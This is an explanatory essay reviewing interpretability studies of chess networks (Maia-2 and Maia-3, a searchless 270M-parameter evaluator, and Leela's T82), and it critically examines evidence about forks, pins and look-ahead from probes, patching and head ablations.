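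The knight fork's shift of 0.86 exceeds the check-only and queen-only shifts combined (0.40 + 0.34 = 0.74). Litman calls this consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. The rook fork would then be less than the sum of its parts, with a shift of 0.52 against a combined 0.63.

The sum counts the general deepening twice. If every move on these boards shifts by about 0.3 anyway, the check adds only 0.10 and the attack on the queen 0.04. A fork that simply combines these effects should therefore shift by 0.44, which makes the knight fork look even more exceptional.

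However, average depths don't add up, so neither comparison tests the claim. Go back to the network with three layers and suppose that the parts of a fork are perfectly additive, so that each layer's effect on the fork is its effect on the check plus its effect on the queen attack:

| | Layer 0, low → high rating | Layer 2, low → high rating | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
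| Queen attack only | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Fork (the sum) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 0.5 → 1.0 |

The fork shifts by half a layer even though neither part shifts, because the part that depends on the later layer has grown. Additive parts can also make the fork shift by less than the sum of their own shifts. If the check and the queen attack always carry equal weight and each shifts from 1.0 to 1.4, the fork shifts by 0.4, which is half that sum.

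Litman could answer the question with head ablations if he kept the signs of each head's effects and applied the interaction formula from his forum posts to them. A result well away from zero for a deeper head would mean that the head responds to the combination. In the smaller model, the interaction stayed near zero until late in the network. Litman leaves the question open and expects transcoders to help settle it.

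### Confidence and the logit lens

Litman found that the centre of mass also moves deeper for moves that become less probable as the rating rises. This suggests that the fork's shift is not just a result of the model's greater confidence in it at higher ratings. The  probability of the best other move falls from 0.13–0.15 at 700 to 0.06–0.09 at 2500, depending on the piece. The probability of blunders falls by a third on the bishop boards and by more than half on the others.

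This rules out confidence as an explanation for the general shift of 0.2 to 0.3 layers. Growing confidence could still explain some or all of the forks' excess over that shift, because the excess comes from comparing a move the model increasingly favours with moves it increasingly rejects. Comparing forks with other moves whose logits rise by the same amount between 700 and 2500 could test this.

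Because the centre of mass ignores the sign of each head's effect, a late head that steers the expert-level model away from a blunder moves the blunder's centre of mass deeper, just as a late head that recommends a fork does for the fork. A deeper centre of mass for a blunder could therefore easily mean that late layers reject it more firmly. Litman says he will study these suppressing heads in later work.

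His second control uses the logit lens instead of head ablations. He records where in the network the fork's logit first passes 75% of its final value. For all four pieces, that point comes later as the rating rises, with only small exceptions.

The two methods agree but share a weakness. Suppose the early layers always bring the fork's logit to 3, and the later layers bring it to 4 at a low rating and 8 at a high one. The thresholds are then 3 and 6, so the fork crosses its threshold later at the high rating even though the early layers produced the same score at both. The lens results therefore confirm that later layers add more to the fork's logit at higher ratings, but they don't show whether the network also first detects the fork later.

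### Would a stronger player compute forks earlier?

There is a good argument for expecting the opposite result. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If layer 2 detects a fork, the next five layers can build on it, perhaps by checking whether the knight can escape afterwards or by weighing the fork against another strong move, but no layers remain to do this if the fork is first detected in layer 7. A skilled network should therefore learn to compute forks early. Litman credits this argument to a conversation with Tom Griffiths, a professor at Princeton.

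Litman had predicted something similar in the first of his forum posts, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*. He expected tactical representations to appear layers earlier as the rating rose, because research on human players, as he summarises it, shows that experts re-represent a position instead of searching more.

His September results point the other way, and to explain them he followed individual heads. (L2H8 means layer 2, head 8.)

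- L2H8 supports forks by all four pieces. Removing it costs a fork between 0.5 and 0.75 logits, at every rating.
- L5H2 and L7H12 contribute little to knight forks at 700. By 2500 their effects have grown four to eight times, and together they account for 30% of the total effect of all 128 heads.

As in the first toy example, the early head's share of the total shrinks only because the deeper heads contribute more. Litman suggests that L2H8 computes something simple and reusable, such as where the forkable pieces are, and that at higher ratings the network adds heads that do more specialised work for each piece.

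Attention maps give this some support. L2H8 attends to valuable pieces that lie diagonally near one another. L5H2 attends along knight moves, most strongly from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it and something else. L7H12 shows a similar but less clean pattern. But Litman drew these maps from a single self-play position. His sweeps also removed L5H2 on boards where the knight only gives check or only attacks the queen, but for those moves he reports the average depth and not the effect of each head, so L5H2 might matter just as much to knight moves that fork nothing.

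The flat curve for L2H8 also counts against the simplest version of reuse, in which L5H2 can support a fork only after receiving a signal from L2H8. Removing L2H8 would then also remove L5H2's contribution, so the loss would grow with the rating. If L2H8 adds 0.6 logits by itself and L5H2's contribution rises from 0.3 to 2.0, the loss should rise from 0.9 to 2.6, but it stays below 0.75. Either the deeper heads get most of the information they use from elsewhere, or other heads compensate when L2H8 is missing.

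Litman could distinguish these cases by removing L2H8 and L5H2 together. If the heads work independently, removing both should hurt performance about as much as the two separate removals combined. If one feeds the other, removing both should hurt less than that. He could also remove L2H8's output from what L5H2 reads, while leaving it in place for the rest of the network.

An early component other than L2H8 could still be the source. The sweep leaves out the MLPs, and Monroe and colleagues' transcoder has a feature in layer 3 that they label as a square where a knight can give check. If such a feature is active at every rating and deeper heads use it more at 2500, that reuse would move the centre of mass deeper. The measure can't separate computing a fork from acting on one, so the result is compatible with the idea that networks compute forks early in order to reuse them. Raising the rating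 leaves the effect of the main early head about the same and greatly increases the effects of two late heads.

Griffiths's argument also doesn't match the experiment because it concerns what a network learns, and Maia-3 learned to imitate players of all ratings at once. Monroe and colleagues sampled its training games so that every skill level was equally represented. Maia-3 uses the same layers to imitate beginners and experts, so if training favours computing forks early, it should do so for both.

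A fairer test would train separate networks on weak and strong players and compare where each first detects a fork. The original Maia used a separate network for each range of ratings. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* comes closer to this test, with networks trained to imitate players of different skill. Many concepts were easier to decode from the networks that imitated stronger players, and simple concepts peaked in earlier layers than complex ones. By that pattern, a fork would peak in a later layer than the attacks that compose it, but the results don't show whether a stronger network detects either of them in an earlier layer than a weaker one does.

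Litman also sees a parallel with people, citing work by van Opheusden and colleagues in which players planned further ahead as they gained expertise. The parallel rests mostly on the word "depth", which means moves ahead for the players and layers for the network. His own puzzle results give no reason to connect the two, since the excess is no larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one, even though a mate in three takes more planning.

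### The same knowledge, used differently

If the network recognises forks equally well at every rating and only acts on them differently, a probe should find them as easily at 700 as at 2500. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. Maia-2 also takes ratings as input, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

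The study used 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move from some higher rating upward. Linear probes for 172 concepts, including seven kinds of fork and ten kinds of pin, averaged about 96% accuracy. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest.

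So the information survives when the model plays badly, but Maia-2's design makes that likely. A convolutional encoder processes the board without the ratings as input, and its output then passes through just two transformer blocks, where the ratings adjust the attention queries. Any information about forks in the encoder's output is therefore available at every rating unless those two blocks erase it. In Maia-3, the ratings enter before the first layer, so they could affect whether the network detects a fork at all. The fork labels also cover only forks already on the board, as they did for AlphaZero.

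To show that Maia-2's internal states at low ratings contain enough information for better play, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer only on states from the highest rating, the share still reached 80.0%.

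These gains probably overstate what the low-rated states contain. At least 43 of the 71 concepts refer to a particular square, for example that an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The researchers kept only positions where the best move deals with the concept, say by capturing on e5. A layer trained on such positions can improve a lot by learning to favour captures on e5, using little else in the state. This would also explain why layers trained for one concept did worse than the original on other concepts at all but the lowest ratings.

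In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues did not retrain the output layer. Instead, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept and amplified them as the model ran. Below 1200, this raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features. The concept features were already active in the low-rated states, so this is better evidence that Maia-2 underuses what it represents when it imitates a weak player.

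That fits Litman's account of late heads that act more strongly at higher ratings, though Jiao and colleagues didn't measure depth and Litman didn't measure whether forks were readable. Training probes for available royal forks at each layer of Maia-3, and comparing them at 700 and 2500, would connect the two results. If the fork became readable at the same early layer for both ratings, the deeper heads would be acting on a fork that the network had already represented. If it became readable earlier at 2500, Litman's original prediction would be right, even though the centre of mass moves the other way.

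## The 270-million-parameter searchless model: a test on pins

Jiao and colleagues judged their edits to Maia-2 by whether it played the best move more often. That standard is harder to apply to the searchless model of Ruoss and colleagues, which outputs an evaluation instead of a move. An edit can change the evaluation of every legal move without changing which one ranks best. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026) found that edits to the model's representation of absolute pins mostly had this effect.

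### From Stockfish's evaluations to a move

To make their training data, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023 and gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years one at a time. They converted Stockfish's scores, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), into winning chances:

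win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

They then divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal buckets, each about 0.78 percentage points wide. Given a position s and a candidate move a, the network outputs a probability for each bucket z. A program runs it once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected value:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(z | s, a) · z.

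In 2024 the searchless model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Leela's T82 network was already stronger. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, T82 scored 2418 without its search program and the searchless model scored 2299, with both evaluating every legal move. In 2026 Monroe and colleagues kept 2299 as the reference point for a new tournament and also compared how much computation the models used. The searchless model needs about 427 billion arithmetic operations per move. Their 191-million-parameter Leela network scored 2374 with 7.6 billion operations when it played its first-choice move, and 2466 with 152 billion when it evaluated every legal move. The searchless model is still a good subject for interpretability work because it plays well and its weights are public.

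### A capture that depends on a pin

In this position White is to move:

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . p . . . p p p
6  . . n . . . . .
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's bishop on b5 pins Black's knight on c6 to the king on e8. The knight seems to protect the pawn on e5, but it can't legally recapture there, so Nxe5 wins a pawn. Two small changes to the board remove the pin:

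| Board | Bishop and king on one diagonal | Pin | Result of Nxe5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown | Yes | Yes | Wins a pawn |
| With a black pawn added on d7 | Yes | No | Loses a knight for a pawn |
| With Black's king on g8 | No | No | Loses a knight for a pawn |

To evaluate Nxe5 correctly, the network has to account for the pin somehow, but it never had to learn the rule against moving a pinned piece. If it were Black's turn, the knight's moves would be illegal. Stockfish gave no values for illegal moves, so the network's outputs for them are arbitrary, and Ruoss and colleagues filter these moves out with a separate program. Researchers therefore can't test for pins by checking whether the model gives a pinned piece's moves a low score.

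### Three baselines for the probe

The pin study trained a linear probe to detect absolute pins from the network's activations. The probe did far better than three baselines, each controlling for a different way a probe could succeed even if the network had learned nothing about pins.

The bitboard baseline is a linear probe trained on the raw board, usually coded as a one or zero for each kind of piece on each square. Such a probe can only add up a weight for each piece on its square, which isn't enough to identify pins. Without the b7 pawn, the position above has four versions with Black's king on e8 or a8 and White's bishop on b5 or d5. The bishop pins the knight in two of them, e8 with b5 and a8 with d5. Each king square and each bishop square appears once in the two boards with a pin and once in the two without, so both pairs have the same total score. The probe therefore can't score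 both pins above a threshold and both other boards below it. It can still beat guessing, because pins are more common when, for example, the opponent has a queen and several bishops. The baseline measures how well a probe can predict pins from such tendencies.

The other two baselines are a network with random weights and a probe trained on random labels, both of which McGrath and colleagues also used in their work on AlphaZero.

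The result suggests that training made pins easier to read, which is a real achievement for a network whose input is a string of text. The squares b5, c6, d7 and e8 lie seven characters apart in that string, and the network had to learn that they form a diagonal. (Monroe and colleagues describe the model as using rotary position encodings, which build in distance along the string. Ruoss and colleagues say that it learned an encoding for each position, which would build in no geometry at all.)

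None of the baselines controls for concepts that accompany pins. Every absolute pin has an enemy bishop, rook or queen in line with the king, so a probe could score well by detecting that alignment and a few signs of a piece in between. As with the concept probes on AlphaZero, a good score also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### Pushing along a pin direction

To test use, the researchers shifted the model's activations along a pin direction. The method is mean-difference patching. In its general form, which Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, set out for a range of networks, one averages the activations h at some layer over examples with a property and over examples without it, and subtracts:

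d = mean of h over boards with a pin − mean of h over boards without one.

During a run, one then replaces h with

h + αd,

where α sets the strength. A positive α should make the board look more like one with a pin to the later layers, and a negative α should do the opposite.

For a small shift, a move's value changes by roughly α(g · d), where g is the value's sensitivity to each activation. Any part of d that overlaps with g contributes, whether or not it relates to pins. Boards with pins probably also have more open lines and more exposed kings on average, and d includes those differences too.

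In the pin study, these shifts changed the model's predicted evaluations. Two further controls undermine the conclusion that the model represents and uses pins, even though the changed evaluations and the accurate probe would normally be good evidence for it.

### A placebo with a larger effect

The first control repeats the experiment with a direction for a broader concept, the geometric alignment of a king with an enemy bishop, rook or queen. The first two boards in the table above both have this alignment, but only one has a pin. If the model's output changed because the original shift added information about a pin, a shift of the same size towards mere alignment should have changed the output less, but it changed the output more.

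The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo's effect didn't come from a large component along the pin direction. Orthogonal directions can both affect a move's value. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has three components and that the value's sensitivities to them are (3, 4, 0). A pin direction of (1, 0, 0) and an alignment direction of (0, 1, 0) are exactly orthogonal, but a shift of one unit changes the value by 3 points along the first and by 4 along the second. The near-orthogonality is also not very informative, because two random directions in this model's 1,024-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

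For the same geometric reason, random directions are poor controls. If the output depended on just 20 (again an invented number) of the 1,024 dimensions, a random shift would have only about 14% of its length in those dimensions. Nearly any direction derived from real features of the board would change the output more. A comparison with random directions therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the pin direction, but not that the direction represents pins. Similarly, Litman's knight head had a large and real effect on forks, but it also affected knight moves in general.

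"Placebo" is a slightly unfair name, however. A medical placebo has no active ingredient, while an enemy bishop in line with one's king is important information that a strong network should respond to. The larger effect of alignment therefore shows only that the size of the effect can't be used as evidence for pins in particular, not that the pin direction does nothing.

Shifts of equal length may not be equally strong interventions. For example, boards with and without an alignment might normally differ by 2 units, and boards with and without a pin by 6. A shift of 6 units would then match the normal difference for a pin but be three times the normal difference for an alignment. One way to address this is to match interventions by how much they change the model's behaviour overall, as Poupart and colleagues do, and then compare the kinds of change they make.

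Poupart and colleagues' own chess experiment shows that an effective direction can still be unspecific. They used Maia-1500, an earlier Maia network that imitates players rated about 1500, and fitted separate directions for forks, pins and skewers (a skewer is like a pin with the more valuable piece in front) from 40 puzzles each. They calculated which shift would most increase the probability of the correct move, rather than using averages. On new puzzles, each direction multiplied that probability by about 1.5 on average for its own tactic. All three directions together multiplied it by about 2.2, and every tactic gained. They count this as a success because the directions combine well, but it probably means that the fork and skewer directions help with pin puzzles, so much of the "pin" direction may be a general push towards sharp, winning moves.

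### Flipped buckets, same move

The second control in the pin study tested whether the pin shift changed the model's recommended move, which depends on the scores of all the candidate moves. The shift changed the most probable bucket for individual candidates far more often than it changed the recommended move.

Suppose a shift has the following effect on three moves in the position above, and the most probable bucket is the one that contains the expected value. The numbers are invented.

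| Move | Value before | Bucket before | Value after | Bucket after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nxe5 | 71.0% | 91 | 69.6% | 90 |
| Bxc6+ | 66.0% | 85 | 64.7% | 83 |
| h3 | 60.5% | 78 | 59.3% | 76 |

All three buckets flip, so the flip rate is 100%. The model still plays Nxe5, and its lead over Bxc6+ has shrunk from 5.0 points to 4.9. To change the move, the shift would have to lower Nxe5 by 5 points more than it lowers Bxc6+. A shift that makes the whole position look a little worse, for instance because the king seems less safe, lowers all the values by about the same amount and doesn't change their order.

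The model's most probable bucket changes easily because the buckets are so narrow. In an even position, one bucket corresponds to less than a tenth of a pawn. If values are spread evenly within their buckets, a change of 0.4 percentage points will move about half of them into a different bucket. The training method adds to this sensitivity, because Ruoss and colleagues trained the model to spread its probability over neighbouring buckets, with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bucket. When a value lies close to a boundary, the two nearest buckets should therefore be almost equally probable, and a tiny change can switch which one is more probable.

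*Policy Gradient Steering* gives a simple example of a direction that separates two kinds of behaviour but doesn't control which one the network chooses. A small network moves an agent across a grid to a goal, which the agent can reach by an upper or a lower route. Poupart and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the lower route from those on the upper route and added the difference to the network's activations. The probability of the agent taking the upper route went from 43% to 41%. At the square where the routes divide, the activations are the same whichever way the agent then goes, so the difference came entirely from squares the agent reached after choosing. A direction built from gradients raised the probability to 82%.

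An unchanged move is also weak evidence that an edit failed, because the best move in many positions with a pin has nothing to do with the pin, and even a perfect edit would not change it. A real change to the board provides a useful comparison. If removing the pin by placing a pawn on d7 changed the model's move in 10% of positions, an edit to the activations that changed it in 8% would be a strong result.

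### Different layers for reading and for changing

The probe worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the most effect. This was true of both the 270-million-parameter model and a 9-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers instead of 16.

The gap makes the probe's best layer a poor guide to where the network uses the concept of a pin. The patching peak is no more reliable, because the placebo showed that much of what patching measures isn't specific to pins. The network could still use a pin representation despite the gap. Later layers could read the pin before it becomes easiest for the probe to detect, and a shift early in the network passes through more layers, any of which can amplify it.

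### A more convincing test

A better test would start from positions where the pin decides the best move, like the one above. Removing the pin from the activations should lower the score of Nxe5, which works only because of the pin, but leave the score of Bxc6+ mostly unchanged, because that move wins at least a pawn either way. The model should switch to Bxc6+, as it presumably would if Black's king were actually on g8. The test would need positions with one clearly best move, because Ruoss and colleagues found that their model plays somewhat at random when several moves reach the top bucket.

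The edit would also need to specify which piece is pinned. A direction that means only "there is a pin somewhere" gives the later layers no information that would distinguish the knight on c6 from any other piece. Karvonen's edits to Chess-GPT worked partly because they concerned one pawn on one square.

Jiao and colleagues have a good way to score such a test. Besides counting best moves, they checked whether Maia-2's move dealt with the relevant concept, for example by moving or defending a threatened piece. In positions where the model was still making mistakes, it failed this check 93.7% of the time. Amplifying features for the concept cut the failure rate to 48.6%, while amplifying random features cut it to 83.8%. A test on pins should replace the random features with features for a closely related concept, such as alignment, amplified by a matched amount.

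Ruoss and colleagues trained one version of the searchless model to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. Its first choice is legal on 99.5% of test boards even when illegal moves aren't filtered out, so it must have learned to avoid moving pinned pieces. With Black to move and a pawn on d7, the knight on c6 is not pinned and can legally move. If the network uses a pin representation, adding the direction for "the knight on c6 is pinned" should make it rule out legal knight moves, while adding the direction for alignment should not.

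## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that the network uses future moves

The pin probe in the searchless model detects a feature of the current board. Jenner and colleagues instead looked for the move that Leela would play after its next one, and tested whether the network uses that later move to choose the next one. Later studies of look-ahead in Leela start from their puzzles, code and three kinds of evidence.

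### The network and its missing history

The team studied T82, the 15-layer transformer from the first section, without its search program. It was the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when the study began. It has 24 attention heads per layer and small MLPs, so attention accounts for an unusually large share of its computation. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier network, rather than on its own games. This training, like that of AlphaZero's network, rewards predicting what a search would find.

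T82 normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one. This complicates activation patching, which needs slightly altered positions, because altering a whole history consistently is much harder than moving one piece. Leaving out the history usually made little difference to Leela's output but sometimes changed it a lot, for unclear reasons. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with and without a history, and all their results are about this altered network. It is as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. A few attention heads that they had already interpreted seemed to keep their functions, though this is only an informal impression.

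### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

The puzzles come from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The "first move" is the one Leela has to find, the "reply" is the opponent's answer, and the "follow-up" is the player's next move, which lands on the "follow-up square".

Many such puzzles are easy to solve by pattern matching, and these would reveal little about look-ahead. To remove them, the team used Little Demon 2, a convolutional network in the Leela family with 390,000 parameters (T82 has 109 million). A puzzle had to pass three tests:

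| Test | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's moves in the line more than 10% | The solution isn't obvious to a weak network |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | The researchers know which future moves to look for |
| Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | There is only one likely reply, so only one follow-up to look for |

About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) passed. The team set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve the later results. In a forum post about the project, Jenner recalls that the results were noisy and the effects often small before the team added the weak network as a filter. Afterwards, effects that they had seen in some puzzles appeared more reliably.

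The filter also raises the share of puzzles in which the first move and the reply land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Sacrifices are probably harder for the weak network, and they matter a great deal for the results.

### A knight sacrifice and a rook mate

In the paper's main example, White plays a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black has to take the knight with the pawn on h7, since White's queen covers g8. This opens the h-file, and White's rook goes from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Here is a simplified position with the same combination:

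```
8  r q . . r . . k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . Q R . N . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The line is Ng6+ hxg6, Rh4 mate. Without the mate on h4, Ng6+ would lose a knight for nothing. A network that plays Ng6+ therefore needs some information about the rook's later move, or about features of the current board that make Ng6+ work.

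For each puzzle, a program looks for a small change that ruins the first move in a way the weak network doesn't notice. It can add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square, which gives a few hundred legal candidates in a typical position. The program then keeps only the candidates that meet these conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
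- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, for example from 10% to about 8%.
- The position doesn't become much better for the player in Leela's estimation. This excludes changes that spoil the old move only by offering a better one, such as leaving a queen free to take.

It then picks the remaining candidate that changes the weak network's move probabilities least. Most of the study's results are falls in the log odds of a move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. For example, a fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

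In the paper's example, the altered square is h6, between h4 and Black's king. Adding a black pawn there in the diagram leaves Ng6+ as check and hxg6 as Black's only legal reply, but the pawn blocks the h-file, so Rh4 no longer attacks the king. The change therefore affects the sacrifice only through what happens two moves later.

### The follow-up square matters in the middle layers

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time. In the example, patching has the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late layer.

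The researchers expected two of these results. The boards differ only on h6, so any difference between the two runs has to start there. It also has to reach the squares of the first move by the end, because the policy head uses only those squares to score the move. The result for h4 was a surprise, because no piece stands there in either version and the two runs start with the same activation on that square. By the middle layers, attention must have brought h4 some information that depends on h6, and Leela's choice of Ng6+ depends on this information.

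The pattern holds on average across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, the results were:

| Square patched | Average fall in log odds | Equivalent to a fall from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up square | 1.88 ± 0.04 | 13% |
| Most influential of the other squares | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 37% |

The second row excludes the altered square and the destinations of the first move and the follow-up. For each puzzle, the researchers took the largest effect among the remaining squares (usually 61), then averaged these maxima. This baseline is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever other square had the largest effect.

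The square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. They also don't know why Leela seems to store information about a move mainly on its destination square rather than its starting square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the patching with the same network and found no significant direct effect for starting squares, even after sorting the puzzles by whether a starting square was also the destination of another move.

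Besides the first move's probability, Leela estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, and this estimate also depends on the follow-up square. When the team measured how patching changed the winning chances, they found much the same pattern. They expected this because both outputs come from the same 15 layers.

### From the follow-up square to the first move

After layer 12, the first move's destination has a larger effect than the follow-up square. Information must therefore move between the two squares, and only attention can move it, so the team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

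In the example, the weight α(g6, h4) in the head's 64 × 64 grid controls how much information g6 receives from h4. Jenner and colleagues noticed that the corresponding weight was often large. In 29.8% of the puzzles, it was the largest of all 4,096 weights in L12H12.

They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, a remarkably large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

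The paper describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. This direction fits look-ahead, in which a later move has to influence the choice of an earlier one. "Backward in time" is a figure of speech, since the information moves between squares within a single pass.

But the effect is large in only slightly more than 10% of puzzles and smaller in most of the rest, so L12H12 can't be the only route. The result also depends heavily on sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares, removing the single weight does less than removing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result. Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely and found the same dependence. In three-move puzzles where only the first move and the reply share a square, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head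 in any group. Its effect was weaker in the other groups, and in two of them no head had a strong effect. Within the sacrifice group, the link from the follow-up square to the first move mattered most when the line ended in checkmate.

It would therefore be more accurate to say that L12H12 often carries information from the follow-up square to the square of a sacrifice, especially in mating attacks. Its first label, like that of Litman's knight head in Maia-3, came from positions where one kind of move was heavily overrepresented.

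In the example, the knight lands on g6 and Black's pawn captures it there, so L12H12 could be sending information about the follow-up move to g6 because it is the square of Black's reply, not because it is the square of the first move. The team tested this on puzzles where the two squares differ by removing the weight linking the follow-up square to the reply's square. This had even less effect than removing the link to the first move's square. The result favours their interpretation, but it comes from the puzzles in which L12H12 matters least.

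### Working out what the rook would do

For h4 to hold useful information about the rook's move, the network has to compute how a rook would move there. Jenner and colleagues suspected that it does this with attention heads that follow the movement of one type of piece. They inspected attention patterns by eye and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, which seem to need separate heads for moving and capturing. For queen moves, the network appears to use mostly the rook and bishop heads.

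To test this, they again blocked information from leaving the follow-up square, this time in the heads that match the piece making the follow-up. In the example, that would mean zeroing the weights through which other squares receive information from h4 in all 29 rook heads. They left the connection to the piece's current square (d4 in the example) intact. This was meant to let Leela still use information about the rook's move to h4, but not about what the rook would attack from there.

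For this test, the researchers used only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the follow-up, so that there would be consequences left to analyse. This excludes the rook mate, which only illustrates the method. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Two controls, blocking the follow-up square in the heads for the other piece types and blocking a random square, had little effect.

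The control with other piece types shows that the damage from blocking the follow-up square depends on which piece will arrive there, as one would expect if the network were analysing that particular move. If the square were important just because a lot happens there, blocking it in the bishop and knight heads should also do damage.

The random square is a weaker control because most squares have no bearing on the tactic. A stricter control would use the same heads but block another square that the same piece can reach, such as d8 for the rook in the diagram. The intervention also sets about 1,800 weights to zero across 29 rook heads, compared with removing one weight from L12H12. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably have many simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead.

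The two sets of ablations suggest that rook heads help to establish what a rook on h4 would do, and that L12H12 then brings the result to g6. They don't show whether Leela starts with an attractive mate on h4 and looks for a move that prepares it, or starts with Ng6+ and checks what could follow. Jenner made this point about the experiments to Filan (2024) in episode *38.3* of the podcast AXRP.

### Reading the follow-up with a probe

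The behaviour of L12H12 also suggested how to build a probe. The probe compares two squares as a head's query and key do:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)),

where t is the destination of the first move, y is a candidate for the follow-up square, h gives a square's activations at some layer, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. (There is also a constant term.) Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then takes the predicted follow-up square and predicts where the moving piece starts.

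In the example, the first probe compares every square with g6 and should give h4 the highest score. The second should then find d4.

The team trained probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12, with an error of about one percentage point. The same probes on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%. (The paper gives the 92% both for the follow-up move and for its destination square alone, so it isn't clear whether it includes the starting square.)

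The 77-point gap shows that the probe doesn't work out the answer entirely on its own. But every puzzle in the test has one best line, so the current position already determines the answer, as it does for a fork or a pin. The researchers also give the probe the square where the first move lands. A probe trained on the weak network's activations would be a useful additional baseline, because it would show how close to 92% a probe can get with a trained network that can't solve the puzzles.

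Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but so did other disturbances. Karvonen's edits made Chess-GPT play as if a pawn were gone, but Jenner's team had no comparable experiment in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different line. The probe therefore shows that information about the follow-up is present, while the claim that Leela uses it relies on patching and ablation.

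### A foreseen move or just a busy square?

However, patching and ablation act on squares, and a square can be important even if the network doesn't represent a future move there. In the diagram, the rook can reach the h-file at h4. A network might need information about h4 to evaluate the safety of Black's king, without representing Rh4 as a move it could play later.

The royal fork from the first section shows how easily this could happen. After Nc7+, the follow-up is Nxa8, so a8 is the follow-up square. Patching a8 would surely lower the score of Nc7+, but a8 already holds Black's queen, and even a crude rule based on the shape of a fork would depend on the queen being there. Forks are therefore a poor test of look-ahead by this method. Puzzles with a follow-up to an empty square, such as h4, are better, but Jenner and colleagues don't report results for these separately from captures.

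Their main argument against the "busy square" explanation is the comparison with the other squares, which usually include the king's square, the squares around it and most of the pieces under attack. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averages less than a third of the effect of the follow-up square. Jenner concludes from this in the interview with Filan that the follow-up squares are unlikely to matter only because they are important to some heuristic.

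This is a strong argument, but the effects behind the average vary a lot between puzzles. Jenner says they tend to be large where they occur, but some puzzles show none, even after filtering. The team looked at some of these puzzles and found reasonable explanations, though Jenner grants that this may not convince readers. A large average is compatible with the network looking ahead in many puzzles and doing something else in the others.

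The way the program alters positions may also favour the follow-up square. It searches for changes that ruin the first move but that the weak network doesn't detect, and spoiling the follow-up is a good way to do this to a sacrifice. The change will then often involve the follow-up square, as the pawn on h6 does. This helps patching find look-ahead if it exists, but it also means the test doesn't treat all busy squares equally. The L12H12 and piece-movement ablations avoid this problem because they set weights to zero instead of using an altered position.

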